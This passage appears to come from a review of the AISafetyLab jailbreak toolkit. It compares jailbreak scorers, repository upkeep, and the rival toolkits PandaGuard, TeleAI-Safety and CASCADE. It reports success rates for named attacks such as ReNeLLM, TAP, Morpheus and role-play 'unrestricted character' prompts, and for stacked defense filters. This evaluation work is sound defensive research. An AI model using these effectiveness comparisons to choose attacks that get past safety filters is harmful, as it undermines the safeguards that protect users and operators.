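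*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two newer sets of human labels. On the first set, 400 answers from four models, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate, better than in the earlier test. JADES was the most accurate, at 92.3%. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, checks how well the answer deals with each and combines the results. Each set of labels came from a team that had also proposed one of the scorers, which could favor that scorer, but JADES came first on both sets.

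The second set is closer to the DeepInception problem. It contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with all outright refusals removed, and human labelers considered only 73 of them successful jailbreaks. A scorer from the test set JailbreakBench was right about 85.5% of these answers, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. The two kinds of error partly canceled out, so the ASR would have been 26% instead of the true 22%. There's no reason to expect them to cancel out for each attack separately, since attacks built on fiction invite one kind of error and those built on ciphers may invite another.

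Neither study tested Llama Guard 3, so its accuracy on the answers from Vicuna-7B is uncertain. It also has a slightly different purpose, which is mainly to classify whether a text contains unsafe content, while Mu's human labels record whether the answer gave the attacker what the request asked for. A violent story can be unsafe without giving the attacker what the request asked for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 papers on testing models by attacking them, found that researchers often adopt their criteria for success from an earlier dataset or scorer without stating them. In its own experiments with eight scorers, the choice of scorer and cutoff changed the ASR and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust.

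Scorer error affects some rows of AISafetyLab's table more than others. When Prompt Guard rejects a prompt, the user gets a fixed apology, which any reasonable scorer will label safe. Its 0% is therefore one of the few results that would hardly change under a different scorer. The undefended model's 61.2% depends far more on the scorer, because its responses include all the stories, garbled text and half-answers that are hardest to score.

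## Use, upkeep and the toolkits that followed

AISafetyLab has a modest following on GitHub. In October 2025 it had 204 stars, which are users' bookmarks, according to GitHub's list of the group's projects. By the following spring it had 235, while SafetyBench, the group's set of multiple-choice safety questions, had 276. In June 2026 OpenTrain, a website that rates the code behind research papers, counted 245 stars and 17 forks, which are copies that other users make to change the code. The code has an MIT license, so anyone may use, change and redistribute it, even commercially, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

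Upkeep has been irregular. The spring list on GitHub dates the last change to AISafetyLab to 29 August 2025. The same list includes changes to other projects as late as 9 March 2026, so AISafetyLab's code apparently went unchanged for more than six months. OpenTrain lists a later change on 21 April 2026, but it is unclear what that change contained.

OpenTrain also found no automatic testing of new code and no tagged releases, which are numbered versions of the software. Without version numbers, two labs can report results from AISafetyLab while running different code. They can avoid this if they remember to cite the identifier that GitHub attaches to every change.

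OpenTrain also warns, perhaps too strongly, that users must work out for themselves which other software the toolkit needs. Zhang and colleagues tell users to install the toolkit with pip, Python's standard installer, which requires a packaging file. OpenTrain looked for four kinds of file, but not for an older kind that would be enough for pip.

### What became of the plans

In March 2025 the project's front page listed five plans: a paper, detailed documentation, a module for explaining how safety works inside a model, methods for multimodal safety, and methods for agent safety. The paper was already out. The other four probably did not become major parts of the toolkit, since its one-line description in June 2026 still listed only attacks, defenses, evaluation and a paper list. Later changes may have included smaller additions.

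The group worked on multimodal safety in projects separate from AISafetyLab, and these did not add multimodal support to the toolkit. JPS is an attack on models that handle images, and MIR-SafetyBench tests how safely such models reason about several images at once.

Zhang and colleagues also promised to keep improving the toolkit and to update its list of safety papers continuously. The list was useful when it appeared, with a short summary of each paper, but it went six months without a change. There's little sign of new methods either. In December 2025 Chen and colleagues still counted 13 attacks and 16 defenses, though they may have taken those numbers from the AISafetyLab paper.

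### Who uses it

Published experiments using AISafetyLab are hard to find. The three later studies discussed below all cite it, but each team built its own software. Luo and Han, for instance, mention it only as one of several earlier comparisons of attacks and defenses.

In March 2026, Hugging Face's page for Zhang and colleagues' paper listed no models, datasets or demos that cited it. This is weak evidence of low use, because work is listed only if people link it to the paper. Even the group's own processed data was missing, though it is on Hugging Face according to the front page. Students and companies can also use a toolkit without publishing anything. Still, a toolkit meant to give researchers a common basis for comparison should appear in their papers, and so far it appears in few.

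TeleAI-Safety, a toolkit that Chen and colleagues built at China Telecom's research institute, closely resembles AISafetyLab. They tested 12 of AISafetyLab's 13 attacks and at least 13 of its 16 defenses, and included all six of its scorers that do not rely on a general chat model. Both projects also have a scorer called PatternScorer, shorten the attack ReNeLLM to "rene", and class the same three attacks as gray-box. Chen and colleagues cite AISafetyLab for its rule-based scorers but don't say that they reused any code. The similarities make some borrowing likely, and AISafetyLab's license would allow it.

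### Larger toolkits

The next toolkit, PandaGuard, came three months after the AISafetyLab paper. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, built it and used it to test 49 models. The table compares PandaGuard with AISafetyLab, TeleAI-Safety and CASCADE, which is Luo and Han's framework for testing combinations of defenses.

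| Toolkit | Attacks | Defenses | Scorers | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafetyLab (February 2025) | 13 | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| PandaGuard (May 2025) | 19 | 12 | 4 | 49 |
| TeleAI-Safety (December 2025) | 19 | 29 | 19 | 14 |
| CASCADE (2026) | 19 | 15 | 1 in the main tests | 9 |

These counts are only a rough guide. Shen and colleagues tested nine of their 12 defenses, and they credit HarmBench with no defenses, although its makers introduced one. Chen and colleagues report 14 models in most places but 17 in their conclusion.

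PandaGuard's main contribution is the range of models it covers, which allows comparisons that a study of Vicuna-7B alone could not make. Shen and colleagues found that newer models were not consistently safer. Some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, did worse than the older Qwen2.5. Within a generation, larger models tended to be safer, whereas the HarmBench team had found that size made no difference. Adding a defense typically cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a third to a half.

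Several attacks and defenses need a second language model to do the rewriting or checking, and a better helper can make a method look better than it is. To control for this, Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the helper throughout, which makes the comparison fairer but may underrate methods that need a stronger helper.

PandaGuard's ASRs are much lower than AISafetyLab's. Its strongest attack, a random search, averaged 24% across the models, while the average for all 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B in AISafetyLab was 61.2%. The two evaluations used different models and different standards for success. Shen and colleagues had a language model rate each answer and counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the maximum score of 10. An answer that contained most of what the attacker wanted could score 8 and count as a failure.

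Results from the larger toolkits also disagree. Without defenses, Claude 3.5 had an ASR below 3% in PandaGuard and 11% in TeleAI-Safety. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were a little over 20% and 50%. So readers still can't compare numbers from different toolkits.

Even within TeleAI-Safety, some comparisons are uneven. Chen and colleagues report that open models were generally easier to attack than closed ones, but they ran 19 attacks on the open models and 15 on the closed ones. The four they left out included Random Search, which had the highest average ASR on the open models. They also found that content filters around the commercial models blocked some of the attacks, so the closed models' lower ASR partly reflects the filters. This makes the results useful for choosing a service, but weaker evidence about the models' own training.

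### Is the criticism of AISafetyLab fair?

Chen and colleagues make two main criticisms of AISafetyLab: it was tested on too few models, and it has no standard dataset.

Chen and colleagues' complaint about models is a fair criticism of the paper, because one old model is a weak basis for conclusions about which defenses work. It does not apply to the software, since AISafetyLab accepts most open models and many commercial ones, and a user can repeat the comparison on something newer. Chen and colleagues tested 14 models for weaknesses, but they tested their 29 defenses only on Vicuna-7B, so those results have the same limitation. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they also did not measure over-refusal.

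The lack of a standard dataset matters more. Zhang and colleagues set out to make results comparable, but two people using AISafetyLab can choose different requests, scorers and settings and get results that can't be compared. A toolkit has to leave those choices open to be useful for different kinds of research, but AISafetyLab could also have offered one recommended set-up, with fixed requests and a fixed scorer, for people who wanted to publish comparable results.

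TeleAI-Safety offers a fixed set of 342 requests in 12 risk categories. Chen and colleagues drew them from four existing collections and kept only requests that well-trained models such as GPT-4 consistently refuse when asked directly. This removes most of the borderline questions that can make a model look unsafe without any attack. They based the categories partly on Chinese law and national standards, and included "political risk" and "commercial violations". A developer elsewhere might not want a model to refuse everything in those categories, so the set is not a neutral standard. The field also already had several such datasets.

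Chen and colleagues also mark AISafetyLab in a comparison table as having no self-developed methods. This is wrong in the ordinary sense of the term, since the group behind AISafetyLab also developed ShieldLM, Goal Prioritization and Safe Unlearning. Chen and colleagues may be counting only methods made for the toolkit itself, but the two they developed, the attack Morpheus and the scorer RADAR, also have separate papers.

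### Equal tries and combined defenses

CASCADE is smaller than TeleAI-Safety but addresses two problems that adding more methods doesn't solve. One is the number of tries each attack gets. Luo and Han put similar attacks into groups and allowed every attack in a group the same number of queries to the target model. A request counts as jailbroken if any try succeeds:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v})$$

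Here $D$ is the set of harmful requests, and $Q_{d,n,v}$ is the $n$-th try of variant $v$ of the attack on request $d$. $I$ is 1 if the scorer marks that try as successful and 0 otherwise. An attack with many variants gets fewer tries of each, so having more variants gives it no advantage.

They gave plain requests, without a jailbreak, the same number of tries. With 80 tries on Vicuna, plain requests succeeded for 98% of the harmful goals. All four attacks in that group did worse, including ReNeLLM at 91% and TAP at 75%. Perhaps the elaborate wording distracted a model that would have complied anyway. On GPT-4o, plain requests reached only 11%, while ReNeLLM reached 87%. Zhang and colleagues saw Vicuna's weak safety training as a reason to choose it, but that weakness makes it hard to tell whether an attack works better than repeating the plain request.

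Equal tries don't make every comparison fair. The groups had between 5 and 80 tries, so an attack from one group can't be ranked against an attack from another. Scoring errors also accumulate. If a scorer wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers independently, the chance of at least one false success in 80 tries would be

$$1 - 0.99^{80} \approx 0.55$$

The 11% for plain requests on GPT-4o suggests that the HarmBench classifier, used as the scorer, rarely made this mistake on ordinary refusals. It could be wrong in this way more often on the more unusual answers that some attacks produce.

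The other problem is how defenses work together. AISafetyLab can stack defenses, but Zhang and colleagues reported results only for single ones. Luo and Han tested combinations within each stage and then across stages, and recommended three combinations for users with different priorities.

| Priority | Before the model | After the model | Average cut in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
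|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard and OSS, then Self Reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard and OSS | Llama Guard and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | Prompt Guard and WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | About zero |

OSS is a filter with 20 billion parameters. Luo and Han measured the cut in attack success rate (ASR) on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and answer quality on three newer models. The filters in the most secure combination have about 43 billion parameters in total, six times as many as Vicuna-7B. On newer models, this combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini and cut the ASR by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it wrongly rejected about 8% of XSTest's harmless questions on each.

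A filter's effect also depends on where it is placed. WildGuard cut the ASR by 79.9% when it checked requests and by 70.8% when it checked finished answers, but checking requests reduced answer quality more, by 9.6% compared with 6.8%. This is probably because suspicious-looking requests often get harmless answers, which a filter can check only after the model has written them.

Prompt Guard alone cut the attack success rate by 54%, which is good for such a small classifier but is another reason to doubt its perfect score in AISafetyLab. AISafetyLab could run parts of these combinations today, since it includes Prompt Guard and Self Reminder. A developer would have to add the other filters as new defenses, along with Llama Guard 3, which the toolkit has only as a scorer.

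Luo and Han's results also show how quickly a collection of attacks becomes outdated. Well-known prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character succeeded at least 95% of the time on Vicuna, but 1% or less on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where plain requests did better. Nearly all the attacks failed in trial runs on the strongest commercial models, which is one reason Luo and Han left those models out.

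They tested only single-message attacks. None of AISafetyLab's 13 attacks builds up a conversation with the target model either, and that may now be the more serious gap. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Morpheus, which adapts its approach over several turns, had an attack success rate of 40% on Claude 3.5, while none of the other 14 attacks exceeded 27%. Morpheus is their own method, so someone else needs to repeat the result.
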